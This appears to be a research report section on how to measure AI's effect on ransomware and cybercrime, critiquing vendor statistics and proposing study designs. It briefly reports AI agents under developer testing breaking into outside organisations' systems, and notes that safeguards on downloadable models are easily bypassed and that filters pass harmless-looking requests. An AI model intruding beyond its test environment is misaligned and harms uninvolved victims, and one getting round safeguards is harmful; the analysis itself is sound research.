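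Some companies combine several of these views. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, draws on Mandiant's investigations, activity on Gemini and the group's own research. Combining sources widens coverage but makes the findings harder to add up, because a Mandiant case involves a victim while a Gemini case may involve only a conversation.

### Matching metrics to risk factors

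For each risk factor, the table shows what a modeller would ideally count, the closest recent figures and their main bias. The weekly attack figure comes from TechIntelPro's *Check Point 2026 Report* (2026), a summary of an annual report by the security vendor Check Point.

| Risk factor | What to count | Closest recent figure | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Criminal groups active during the year | CrowdStrike: 281 named groups, 24 of them new in 2025 | Includes spies and activists, and a tracked group may be inactive |
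| Attempts per actor | Attempted intrusions by each group | TechIntelPro: 1,968 attacks per organisation per week in 2025. CrowdStrike: 198 intrusions in 2025 by the most active ransomware group | "Attack" can mean an automated probe, and vendors see mainly their own customers |
| Probability of success | Share of intruders who get past a given step | CrowdStrike: an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine in 2025 | Leaves out intruders who never reached one |
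| Damage per success | Payments, recovery costs and insurance claims | Chainalysis: $813 million in ransom payments in 2024. CrowdStrike: average recorded ransom demand down 80.6% in 2025 | Covers payments to known accounts, or demands that became public |

The number of actors rises whenever CrowdStrike names a new group, so it partly reflects how much effort the company puts into naming groups. CrowdStrike also tracks 150 clusters of activity and emerging groups outside the named list. If analysts later decide that the same people are behind two clusters, the count changes even though no criminal has joined or left.

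Check Point and SaferAI count very different things as attempts. The average organisation in Check Point's data faced 1,968 attacks a week, almost as many as the 2,000 a year that SaferAI's small-business baseline assigns to all ten of its groups combined. Check Point's total presumably includes automated probes that its products block instantly, while an attempt in SaferAI's model takes a group several person-days on average. Check Point's weekly figure has risen 70% since 2023, or about 30% a year, but attempts of the kind SaferAI models could have grown much faster or not at all.

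Intrusions by a named group are closer to what the model needs. Punk Spider, which uses the Akira ransomware, was the most active ransomware group in CrowdStrike's data. Its 198 intrusions were up 134% from the year before, which implies about 85 that year. The name may cover many affiliates, so a modeller should use the growth rate rather than the count.

Few failed attacks become public, so a rise in break-ins can mislead. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 600 succeed. Cheap AI then leads them to make 2,000 attempts, many against better-defended targets, and 1,000 succeed. Their success rate has fallen from 60% to 50%, but a responder who sees only the break-ins would record a 67% rise and might conclude that attackers had become more skilled.

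Vendors can measure the later steps more easily, because they can log intruders whom defenders stopped part-way. If 300 out of 500 intruders reach a second machine, a modeller can compare that 60% with the model's estimated probability of spreading through the network. CrowdStrike's "breakout time" covers the same step but measures only speed. The average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84, 62, 48 and then 29 in 2025. It could keep falling even if a smaller share of intruders spread.

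Damage figures are the least reliable metrics. CrowdStrike suggests that the 80.6% fall in the average recorded ransom demand came partly from fewer gangs disclosing their demands, and demands don't measure what victims paid. A single event can also dominate a total. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole cryptocurrency worth $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit, almost twice the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced worldwide in 2024. A yearly total that included this theft would be a poor measure of ransomware damage.

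### How leak-site counts rise without new attacks

Gangs that practise double extortion run websites where they name victims and publish stolen files. Anyone can count the names, which makes these "leak sites" a tempting source for the number of successful attacks. But gangs use the sites to put pressure on victims who refuse to pay, so victims who pay promptly mostly never appear. The count therefore depends on three quantities:

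victims listed = successful attacks × share who do not pay × share of those whom the gang lists

The table assumes, for simplicity, that gangs list every victim who refuses and nobody who pays.

| | Successful attacks | Share who pay | Victims listed | Change in listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | – |
| Fewer victims pay | 1,000 | 30% | 700 | +40% |
| Fewer attacks, and fewer victims pay | 900 | 30% | 630 | +26% |
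| More attacks, and more victims pay | 1,250 | 60% | 500 | 0% |

If the payment rate falls from 50% to 30%, leak-site listings rise by 40% when the number of attacks stays the same, and by 26% when attacks fall by a tenth. In the last row, attacks increase by a quarter but the number of listings doesn't change.

This bias is large enough to matter for real figures. CrowdStrike's index of criminal activity shows a 35.2% rise in "BGH Leaks" in 2025 ("big game hunting" is its term for ransomware attacks on large organisations). A fall in the payment rate from 50% to about 32% would be enough to explain that rise. Check Point reported a 53% increase in extorted victims. If its figure also comes from leak sites, a fall in the payment rate from 50% to 23.5% would explain it.

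A fall in the payment rate can explain only a limited rise in leak-site listings, because the rate cannot go below zero. If 30% of victims paid at the start, as SaferAI's baseline assumes, listings could rise by at most 43% without more attacks. If 56% paid, as in the Sophos survey, they could rise by at most 127%. The invented prediction in the earlier example, a rise from 40 attacks to 88, is an increase of 120%. A fall in payments could produce an increase that large in listings if the starting rate were 56%, but not if it were 30%. A modeller who expects a large effect can therefore still learn something from leak sites if the starting payment rate is known to be low.

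A modeller can correct for this by dividing the number of listings by the share of victims who do not pay. This requires a payment rate for the same victims from another source, and small errors in that rate have a large effect. If the modeller knows each year's rate in the example only to within five percentage points (45% to 55% in the first year and 25% to 35% in the second), the corrected change in attacks could be anywhere from a fall of 16% to a rise of 18%.

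AI may also change the payment rate. If it helps a gang search stolen files for the most damaging documents, more victims may pay. Damage per successful attack would then rise while fewer names appeared on the leak site, and someone who treated the site as an attack count would wrongly conclude that attacks had fallen. The share of non-payers whom gangs list can also change, for example if a gang closes its site or starts naming organizations it never attacked.

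### What CrowdStrike's 89% counts

CrowdStrike reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025. This figure depends on which attackers CrowdStrike has seen using AI, so it is not a reliable measure of uplift. The company does not define "AI-enabled adversaries" in the report's chapter on AI, the press release issued the same day (CrowdStrike, 2026), or the summary on its website (CrowdStrike, 2026). Nor does it give the number of attacks in either year or the number of groups that qualify.

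The count seems to include every attack by a group that CrowdStrike has labelled AI-enabled, whether or not AI played a part. A chart in the AI chapter names four groups that use AI and shows increases in incidents of 109%, 134%, 16% and 88%. The 134% matches the growth in all of Punk Spider's intrusions. Punk Spider has used AI-generated scripts to extract passwords from backup software, and probably also to shut down databases and destroy evidence, but its intrusions without these scripts would apparently count too.

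This distinction disappeared as the figure spread. The press release's headline refers to "AI-enabled attacks", and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* reported that the number of such attacks had nearly doubled. The press release also misstates a 42% rise in the number of vulnerabilities exploited before public disclosure, claiming instead that attackers exploited 42% of all vulnerabilities before disclosure. Modellers should therefore take figures from the full report.

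An 89% rise in attacks by groups labelled AI-enabled could appear even if AI had no effect on anyone's attacks. Suppose a vendor tracks 100 groups that each make 20 attacks a year, and labels 10 of them AI-enabled in the first year and 19 in the second. Attacks by labelled groups rise from 200 to 380, or 90%, although no group attacks more often. More groups may have adopted AI, or analysts may have become better at spotting it. If the same 40 groups used AI in both years, analysts would produce the whole increase by identifying 48% of them instead of 25%.

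CrowdStrike may instead follow the same groups through both years, since it says that most groups that adopted AI increased their attack volume. This avoids the growing list but introduces another bias, because analysts have more chances to catch a busy group using AI. Suppose again that 100 groups make 20 attacks each in the first year. In the second year, for reasons unrelated to AI, half make 10 attacks each and half make 30, so the total stays the same. All the groups use AI equally, and analysts notice it in 2% of attacks. They will label about 18% of the quieter groups and 45% of the busier ones. Attacks by the labelled groups will appear to have risen by 21%.

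A reader would need the growth among groups without the label to interpret the 89%. The overall figure also mixes different kinds of activity. Famous Chollima, one of the four groups in the chart, is a North Korean operation whose members get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Its activity more than doubled in 2025. If Famous Chollima accounts for much of the increase, the 89% has little relevance to a ransomware model.

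CrowdStrike's technical findings are more modest than its headline. The company judges that AI mainly improves existing methods and that attackers have not adopted AI agents at scale. It examined Lamehug, Russian malware that uses a language model to generate commands, and found it not meaningfully more effective than traditional malware. Attacks with Lamehug belong in any count of AI use, even though the AI may provide almost no uplift.

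The labels could still help with one part of a prediction, the share of groups that use AI. Dividing the number of labelled groups by the number under observation would give a rough minimum for that share. This ratio would not show how much AI increases the attacks of a group that uses it.

### Google and Check Point on autonomous attacks

Two major reports from the summer of 2026 seem to disagree about how much of an attack AI now runs. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* concludes that AI has gone from assisting attackers to operating live intrusions. It cites espionage campaigns linked to China and a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* adds that AI generated thousands of commands across dozens of sessions in such intrusions, with minimal human direction. Two months later,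 Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets.

The cases behind these statements are more alike than the conclusions drawn from them. Mandiant investigated an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. The AI handled the scanning, fixed errors and changed network addresses without manual intervention, but a person had set up the campaign. Check Point could reasonably say that AI operated this attack, and Google that it was not fully autonomous. The two companies use different thresholds for autonomy, so the difference between their reports is not evidence of a change between July and September.

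Neither Check Point's nor Google's figures give a rate of AI-assisted attacks. Check Point found that detections of long "prompt injections", instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. It also found that the share of high-risk prompts from companies' own staff rose from 2% to 4%. The first figure measures attacks on AI systems, and the second measures a risk of leaks. Google reported thousands of stolen credentials in Mandiant's case and more than 23,800 passwords, keys and other secrets on a single criminal server. These numbers measure the size of individual hauls, not how many attacks took place or how many attackers used AI.

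By November 2026 Google had changed its language. Its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* describes attackers who use AI to scan software updates, work out which flaw each update fixes and build an attack on it without human involvement. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in the next three to six months. Someone who had predicted that "autonomous attacks will appear in 2026" could cite Google for or against the prediction. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by writing down in advance which steps the AI must perform and what a person may still do.

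The November findings are more useful for deciding which risk factor to test. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. If he is right, AI's effect should be easiest to see in the number of attempts per actor.

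Detection could also distort any future count of these cases. Check Point describes a developer who used AI to produce VoidLink, an 88,000-line attack framework, in under a week. According to Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), nothing in the code revealed that AI was used, and this was discovered only because the operator made a mistake. Check Point said in an earlier text, republished by IT Voice, that every operation it described had been discovered through attackers' errors or monitoring by providers, and none through the victims' own controls. By contrast, Google's November edition describes attackers who, for now, sacrifice stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. If they become more careful, the number of known AI-assisted attacks could fall while actual use rises.

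### When the observer changes

A vendor's intrusion count can rise because the vendor sees more. In 2025, CrowdStrike extended its threat-hunting service to data from other companies' security products. It could then find intrusions it would have missed in 2024, so part of any increase between the two years may reflect the wider coverage. Adding customers has the same effect. If a vendor detects 40% more intrusions but has 25% more customers, the rate per customer has risen by only 12%.

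Dividing by the number of customers doesn't solve the problem if the new customers differ from the old. A vendor that starts selling to hospitals will see more attacks on hospitals, and a company that buys protection just after a breach may be an unusually attractive target. Counting only companies that were customers throughout both years removes most of this effect, but it leaves out firms that go bankrupt or switch vendors after an attack.

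Reporting rules affect police and government figures in a similar way. If 1,000 firms are attacked each year and a new law raises the reporting rate from 20% to 50%, the official count rises from 200 to 500. A modeller should record the date of every such change before the test period begins and, where possible, leave out categories that a new rule covers. Insurers' figures need the same care when policies change, since a higher deductible (the part of a loss the policyholder bears) removes small claims from the data.

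Vendors also have a commercial interest in alarming figures. CrowdStrike, Check Point and Google all sell products against the threats they describe, and Google's November announcement promotes one of these products by name. This probably affects which numbers they publicise, though it does not make the numbers false. In CrowdStrike's crime index for 2025, the measure of denial-of-service attacks fell by 38.9%, and recorded ransom demands also fell steeply. The press release mentions neither fall and highlights many increases. A modeller who picks a figure from the headlines after the report comes out will tend to find growth, so the registration should name the metric before the next edition appears.

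AI developers have more mixed incentives. A report on blocked misuse shows that a company is watching its users, but a large number of cases could suggest that its safeguards are weak. A company may also publish fewer cases because it bans users faster, or more because it has hired more investigators.

### Intrusions by AI systems under test

In 2026, AI agents being tested by their developers broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents should not be counted as misuse, because SaferAI's models start with the number of actors who choose to attack, and in these cases nobody chose to attack or stood to profit. They were accidents, and a model of accidents would need different risk factors, such as the number of tests, the chance that an agent leaves the test environment and the harm it does outside.

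Including attempts made during tests could seriously distort a misuse metric, because one test can involve many agents and a great many attempts. If a single test produced 1,000 attempts against outside systems, adding them to the small-business baseline of 2,000 would raise the yearly total by half, although no criminal had done anything new. The victim may not know at first where the attack came from, so a vendor might record it under an unknown group and correct the entry months later. Modellers should ask vendors how they handle such corrections and wait for the revised figures before scoring a prediction.

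The incidents are still evidence of what an AI system can do against real defences, which benchmarks and simulated networks cannot fully reproduce. A modeller could therefore use them alongside those tests as key risk indicators. However, they may overstate what criminals can do with the same system. A developer can run a model without its usual safeguards and with plenty of computing power, while Google describes the cost of premium models and computing as one of the main barriers for attackers. Some attackers avoid that cost by stealing access. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that prices for stolen AI accounts and credentials more than doubled in 2026.

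Analysts should decide in advance how to classify borderline cases, and the most practical rule is to ask whether a person set out to attack someone. If a criminal launches an agent against one company and it breaks into another without being instructed to, the incident is misuse because the criminal started an attack. It is also misuse if a thief steals a developer's test system and uses it for extortion. A security test with the target's permission is neither misuse nor an accident. Estimates of total harm from AI should include both misuse and accidents but report them separately, so that a rise in one cannot hide a failed prediction about the other.

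### Criteria for a usable metric

A metric can support a test if it has a stable definition, a known denominator, a long history and frequent publication. The definition should be clear enough that two analysts with the same case file agree on whether to count the case. The denominator is the population the cases come from, such as the customers a vendor monitors or the intrusions it detects.

A long history shows how much a metric normally moves, though not why it moved. Breakout time fell by 14%, 26%, 23% and 40% in successive years, so a further fall of 20% would be unremarkable. A single comparison between two years, such as the 89% figure, doesn't show the usual variation.

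Frequent publication lets the modeller match the data to the test period. If a system meets the capability condition in March and a 12-month test starts in June, the test spans two calendar years, and yearly figures will include months outside it. Google publishes its AI report about once a quarter, but each edition presents new cases instead of counting the same thing again, so the editions do not form a time series.

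| Metric | Definition | Denominator | History | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak-site listings | Victims whom gangs name | Unknown number of victims, including those who paid | Several years | Continuously |
| Check Point's attacks per organisation | "Attack" needs defining | Organisations | From at least 2023 | At least yearly |
| CrowdStrike's breakout time | Time from first access to a second machine | Only intrusions that spread | From 2021 | Yearly |
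| CrowdStrike's attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" | Not stated | Not stated | Two years | Yearly |
| Google's AI cases | Varies between cases | None | From 2025 | About quarterly |

None of these metrics meets all four criteria, so a modeller will probably have to ask a vendor for unpublished counts. Without naming customers, the vendor could supply, for each quarter, the number of customers it monitored throughout, the intrusions it detected by a fixed list of groups and the furthest attack step each intruder reached. It should also record whether analysts found signs of AI use, looked and found none, or could not tell. It should save its definitions and database queries before the test period starts and run the same queries on earlier years. If it later has to change a definition, it should count under both the old and new definitions for at least a year so that the modeller can connect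 the two series.

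## Why attack trends are hard to attribute to a capability level

Even a vendor that counted attacks the same way for years could not tell from the count alone why it had changed. Murray and colleagues consider this the core issue in using threat intelligence as ground truth. The best AI systems improve so quickly that the supposed cause (AI capability) and the measured effect (an attack metric) change together.

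This joint movement involves four separate problems:

- AI capability rises so steadily that its effect looks the same as the effect of time passing (collinearity).
- Other causes of attacks change over the same period (confounding).
- Two unrelated series that both drift can appear closely related (spurious regression).
- Even if AI did cause a change, the model responsible may be older or weaker than the best one available at the time (level attribution).

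### Capability rises almost in a straight line

The simplest way to separate the effect of AI from everything else is a regression:

attacks = a + b × capability + c × time + error

Here "attacks" is a monthly count and time is in years. b is the number of extra monthly attacks per additional point of capability, and c is the yearly change in monthly attacks due to everything else that changes steadily. The error is random variation from month to month.

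A modeller could measure capability with the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models in September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated growth of about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before.

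Suppose the monthly attack count rises by 14 each year. At least three explanations would fit that rise equally well. If capability rose by exactly 14 points a year, the data would determine only the sum 14b + c, where b is the change in the monthly count per capability point and c is the yearly change from everything else.

| Explanation | b | c | Yearly change while capability keeps rising | Yearly change if capability stops rising |
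|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the whole rise | 1 | 0 | +14 | 0 |
| AI has no effect | 0 | 14 | +14 | +14 |
| AI adds 28 and other changes remove 14 | 2 | −14 | +14 | −14 |

The explanations disagree only about what would happen if capability stopped rising, and the data contain no such period.

The actual series is not perfectly straight, but it is close. Epoch lists 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and the correlation between their scores and release dates is 0.99. A list of records can only go up, which makes the correlation higher than it would be for all models. But even a slightly lower correlation causes serious trouble. Compared with a capability series unrelated to time, a correlation of r multiplies the variance of the estimate of b by

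1 ÷ (1 − r²)

A correlation of r = 0.98 makes the variance about 25 times as large as it would be with no correlation, and the standard error about five times as large. With Epoch's 13 records, the standard error is about seven times as large.

Suppose b is really 1 and c is 0, the monthly count varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10, and the modeller has two years of data, in which capability rises by 28 points. Without the time term, the 95% interval for b would typically run from about 0.5 to 1.5. With the time term, and a correlation of 0.98 between capability and time, it would run from about −1.6 to 3.6. The modeller could not tell whether the two-year rise in AI capability had removed 46 attacks a month or added 102. To get the narrower interval back, the modeller would need about 25 times as many months of similar data, or fifty years.

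Leaving out the time term doesn't solve the problem, because the regression then estimates b + c/14 instead of b. If AI had no effect and other causes added 14 attacks a year, as in the second row of the table, the modeller would get an estimate of 1 with the same narrow interval.

Only periods when capability is above or below its straight-line trend help separate b from c. Epoch's record scores typically differ from that line by about one point, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores. For example, the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165. Scores also change between editions of the index. In a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, a record at its release. Its score in the later edition is 154.6, which was not a record when the model was released.

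Random errors in the capability scores also bias the estimate of b towards zero. If half the variance of these departures were measurement error, the estimate would average half the true effect. The modeller should at least record which edition of the index a prediction uses, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to a new statistical method in November 2026.

A different general measure of capability is unlikely to help much. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by the time a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" grows exponentially, but Epoch AI notes that its logarithm is also roughly linear over time. A longer series would not help much either. If capability rose by 8 points a year for two years and by 15 a year for the next two, its correlation with time would still be 0.99. The actual change in pace, around April 2024,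 came only two months after police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit, so the effects of the two on attacks are hard to separate.

A measure of cyber skills might rise less regularly than Epoch's general index. According to AISI, two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. The highest score on Epoch's index rose by only about 3 points that month.

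### Other causes of attacks change too

In 2024, the best score on Epoch's index rose from 126 to 143. Over the same year, ransomware payments fell by 36%, after exceeding $1 billion in 2023, according to Chainalysis figures that Murray and colleagues cite. Other factors, such as police action or more victims refusing to pay, are a more likely explanation for the drop than better AI protecting companies from extortion.

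Many things besides AI can change the number of attacks. If fewer victims pay, some gangs may give up while others attack more companies to earn the same amount. When police break up a large ransomware operation, attacks may fall until its affiliates join other operations. A government in conflict with the victims' countries may stop pursuing gangs on its territory. Companies may improve their backups or fix software flaws faster. A new reporting rule can also raise the official count even if attacks don't increase.

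The time term in the regression accounts for these causes only if their combined effect changes at a constant rate. A police raid or a new law usually has a sudden effect, and the regression can wrongly attribute that effect to AI if it occurs when AI capability is above or below its linear trend.

Collinearity makes this mistake much larger. Suppose capability is one point above its line in half the months and one point below it in the others, and the months above the line each have 10 more attacks than the others for unrelated reasons. The regression will attribute those 10 attacks to the two-point difference in capability, adding 5 to the estimate of b. Over a rise of 28 points, it will wrongly attribute 140 attacks a month to AI.

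A modeller can add measured causes, such as the payment rate, to the regression. This works for causes that AI doesn't affect, but AI may influence attacks through some of the others. If AI helps gangs get more victims to pay, for example, the higher profits may lead to more attacks. Holding the payment rate constant would remove this part of AI's effect from the estimate. Each added cause also gives the regression another coefficient to estimate from the same data. With eight quarterly counts, a regression that includes capability, time and four other causes has only one more observation than it has coefficients.

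### Unrelated trends can look related

Two time series can be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other and no specific third factor affects both. In *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), the British statistician Udny Yule compared the share of marriages in England and Wales that took place in the Church of England with the death rate. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, with a correlation of 0.95, although church weddings had no plausible effect on mortality.

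The economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974) that the usual statistical tests often find relationships in such data where none exist. They simulated pairs of unrelated "random walks", series in which each value is the previous one plus a random change. A test that should wrongly find a relationship in 5% of the pairs found one in about three-quarters of them.

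The test fails because it treats each observation as new information. In a random walk, a chance increase carries over into every later value, so neighbouring values are nearly the same. Attack counts may behave similarly, since a gang that recruits more affiliates in March usually still has them in April. If the errors in successive months have a correlation of 0.8, 24 months of data give about as much information about the average as three independent months. The intervals calculated above assume independent errors, so they would probably be too narrow for real attack data. Persistent errors are harder to notice than collinearity because they can make a meaningless estimate look precise instead of visibly uncertain.

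CrowdStrike's breakout time, the average time intruders take to reach a second machine, fell almost linearly from 2021 to 2025. Its five yearly figures have a correlation of −0.998 with the calendar year, so any quantity that rose steadily over those years would appear to explain the decline.

Whether the trend appears to have changed as AI improved can also depend on how the change is measured. Breakout time fell by 36 minutes (37%) in the two years to 2023 and by 33 minutes (53%) in the next two, so the decline sped up in percentage terms but not in minutes. The modeller has to choose between minutes and percentages before looking at the data, and little in the data shows which is right.

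### Attackers don't use the best model

Even if a modeller could prove that AI caused a rise in attacks, they would still need to know the capability level of the AI the attackers used, because SaferAI's estimates are tied to particular levels. The best benchmark score at the time is a poor guide to how capable that AI was.

Attackers may not have access to the best model. A developer can give a new system to selected customers first or keep it for internal use, and Epoch's table has a category for unreleased systems. Cost can also limit access, since five of the 13 record-setting models are "pro" versions of OpenAI's models, which use more computing power and cost more than the standard versions.

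Safeguards further reduce usable capability, but more for some tasks than others. A filter may block a request to write a working exploit but allow harmless-looking requests to translate an email or debug a script. An attacker could therefore get a model's full capability at one step of an attack and very little of it at another.

Downloadable models avoid many of these limits. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that these models' safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. The most capable downloadable model is therefore a rough minimum for what a well-organised gang could use. The minimum is lower for gangs with little money. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models' performance within a year.

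The distance between the closed and open frontiers depends on what researchers measure.

| Measure | How far open models trail closed ones |
|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | About 7 months |

GLM-5.2 is a downloadable model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On AISI's narrow tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on longer attacks against simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI systems, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. A modeller who assumed a four-month lag for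 a complete ransomware attack might therefore overestimate what attackers could do with a downloaded model.

The lag also varies. AISI's earlier internal tests found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The two figures for Epoch's general index don't match exactly, because gaining 8 points at 14 points a year would take almost seven months, not four. Recording the actual scores and dates is safer than assuming a fixed lag.

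Criminals need time to learn about a capable model, test it and build it into their tools. Suppose gangs mainly use downloadable models that are four months behind the best ones, and take another eight months to adopt them. A rise in attacks in June 2026 would then reflect what the best models could do by June 2025. The highest score on Epoch's index was about 162 in June 2026, up from 148 a year earlier. A regulator who blamed the newest models might require safeguards only for systems that score above 162, which would exclude the models that caused the rise.

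The regression cannot reveal the length of this delay. If capability rises by 14 points a year and attacks respond after L years, the equation becomes

attacks = (a + b × starting capability − 14bL) + (14b + c) × time + error

The delay affects only the constant in brackets, which the modeller estimates from the same data. A three-month delay and a two-year delay would therefore fit a straight-line trend equally well.

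Attacks can keep rising after capability stops improving, because more gangs adopt existing models. Suppose access to a model triples the number of attacks a gang makes, and the share of gangs using it grows from 10% to 40%. The average number of attacks per gang rises from 1.2 to 1.8 times the level without AI, a 50% increase. If the share stayed at 10%, the same increase would require a model that multiplied each of those gangs' attacks by nine. Someone who saw only the total number of attacks could not tell whether more gangs were using an old model or a new model was much more capable.

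### Recording both frontiers

SaferAI advises anyone estimating the causal effect of AI to track the frontier of both closed and open models over time. Murray and colleagues reason that the two kinds enable different uses and therefore affect different metrics. For example, a closed model may be better at running a long attack, while an open model can be downloaded and used without leaving records with the developer.

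A dated record can rule out some explanations for a rise in attacks. If attacks start to rise in May, a model released in June did not cause the increase.

However, recording both frontiers does not remove the collinearity. In Epoch's table, the successive records for downloadable models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GLM-5.2 in June 2026, also correlate with their dates at 0.99. A regression that included both frontiers and time would have to separate the effects of three variables that rise almost linearly, instead of two.

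The record also cannot show which model attackers used, how many of them used it or how well. Gangs may use closed models for some steps and open ones for others, or neither. Learning this requires evidence from the attacks themselves, such as a developer's account logs or traces of a particular model in malware. If the modeller tracks only a general index, the frontiers may not reflect the skills that matter for the attack.

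### Defenders and developers respond

Defenders and AI developers react to attacks, and often to the mere prospect of them. The discussion so far has ignored these reactions and assumed that influence runs only from capability to attacks.

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their risk models, reasoning that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders, although one of the two works they cite for this is about biology. If they are right, a new AI model would cause attacks to rise and then fall back as defenders caught up. A yearly count could hide much of this rise and fall, since it would combine the months before and after defenders responded.

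Attack trends depend on how defenders respond as well as on what attackers can do. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, had turned security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox web browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. An attacker could use such an exploit only until the update arrived, so Firefox's developers could reduce the danger by delivering updates sooner. If they did, the number of successful attacks might not change, even though attackers had gained a new ability.

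AI developers can also change what attackers can use. After a wave of attacks, a company may ban accounts, strengthen its filters or limit a model to verified customers. These measures would make the model less useful to criminals without changing its benchmark score. Attack counts would then fall at the same level of capability, and a regression on the best score would underestimate what the model could do without restrictions. Some attackers would switch to downloadable models, which no company can withdraw once people have copies. A criminal who lost access to the best closed model in 2026 could still use a downloadable model about 8 points behind it on Epoch's general index.

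These reactions may be strongest when capability jumps, which is also when a modeller can best separate the effect of capability from the effect of time. AISI notes that the jumps of April 2026 prompted international warnings to act. If companies responded by fixing their systems, defences improved at about the same time as the models, and an attack count for that spring would combine the two effects.

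A flat trend in attacks does not prove that AI gives attackers no uplift, because attacks might otherwise have fallen. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting into a network from 60% to 66%, as SaferAI's simulated experts expected for the AI of October 2025. If better defences stop one in eleven of the intrusions that would otherwise succeed, the observed rate stays at 60%. A test with unchanged defences would still show the rise to 66%.

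Still, other changes can hide only so much. The table shows how far they would have to reduce attacks to keep the count flat.

| Uplift in attacks from AI | Reduction from other causes needed for a flat trend |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 17% |
| 1.5 times | 33% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 90% |

Ransomware payments fell 36% in 2024. If unrelated causes reduced a metric by that much in one year, they could hide an uplift of up to 1.56 times, but not a threefold one. SaferAI therefore has better grounds for treating a flat trend as strong evidence against a predicted tenfold rise in damages than it would for a predicted 20% rise. A modeller who attributes a flat trend to better defences should have separate evidence that defences improved enough to explain it, such as records of how quickly companies installed security updates before and after the AI model's release.

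## Study designs that can separate AI's effect from the trend

A regression on the total number of attacks cannot separate AI's effect from the effects of other things that change steadily. A modeller can do better by comparing two sets of attack data that AI should affect differently and other causes should affect alike. The sets can cover different parts of an attack, periods when attackers could and could not use an AI model, or attackers who did and did not use AI.

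### Comparing steps of the attack

Murray and colleagues expect a large effect of AI to show up in the success rate or the number of attempts at particular steps. Before seeing any data, the modeller can register which steps the risk model predicts AI will help most and which it predicts will change little. The modeller then checks whether success rates or attempts grow faster at the first set of steps than at the second. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

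Suppose a security vendor records 100 break-ins through newly disclosed software flaws in one year and 180 in the next. Break-ins with bought passwords, where the model expects little help from AI, rise from 100 to 130. The relative rise is

(180 ÷ 100) ÷ (130 ÷ 100) = 1.38

If the vendor gained customers or police shut down a large gang, and this changed both counts by the same factor, the effect cancels out and the modeller does not have to measure it. The method assumes that without AI both counts would have grown by the same factor.

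If the figures are actual counts of independent break-ins, the result's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.97 to 1.98, so chance could explain the whole difference. With ten times as many break-ins of each kind, the interval would narrow to 1.24–1.55. It would widen again if one group were behind many of the break-ins.

The modeller can test the assumption against earlier years. If break-ins through software flaws were already growing 10% faster each year before capable AI existed, the modeller should expect a ratio of 1.10 without AI, which leaves only a factor of 1.26 to explain. CrowdStrike's breakout time fell by 14% from 2021 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of 2022. Without this check, a study that started in 2023 could credit AI with a decline that had already begun. Even a long history of equal growth cannot prove the assumption, because a serious flaw in one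 popular product could raise one of the counts in the test year alone.

SaferAI's estimates already imply a ranking of attack steps by how much AI helps. For the AI of October 2025, its simulated experts expected the success rate for running code to rise from 50% to 61%, and the rate for encrypting files to rise only from 80% to 82%. If every attacker uses AI, the success rate for running code should therefore rise by a factor of 1.19 relative to the rate for encrypting files. If 30% use it, the factor is about 1.06.

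Conversations among criminals suggest a different ranking. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied 97,895 AI-related threads posted on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025. They found that AI had mainly changed already highly automated work, such as running social media bots, manipulating search results and some romance scams. They also found that it had done little to lower the skill barrier, and that beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of AI. The study did not cover organised crime groups or state hackers, so its ranking may not hold for ransomware. A modeller could still register a rival prediction based on it, that the largest growth will be in approach emails and routine administration.

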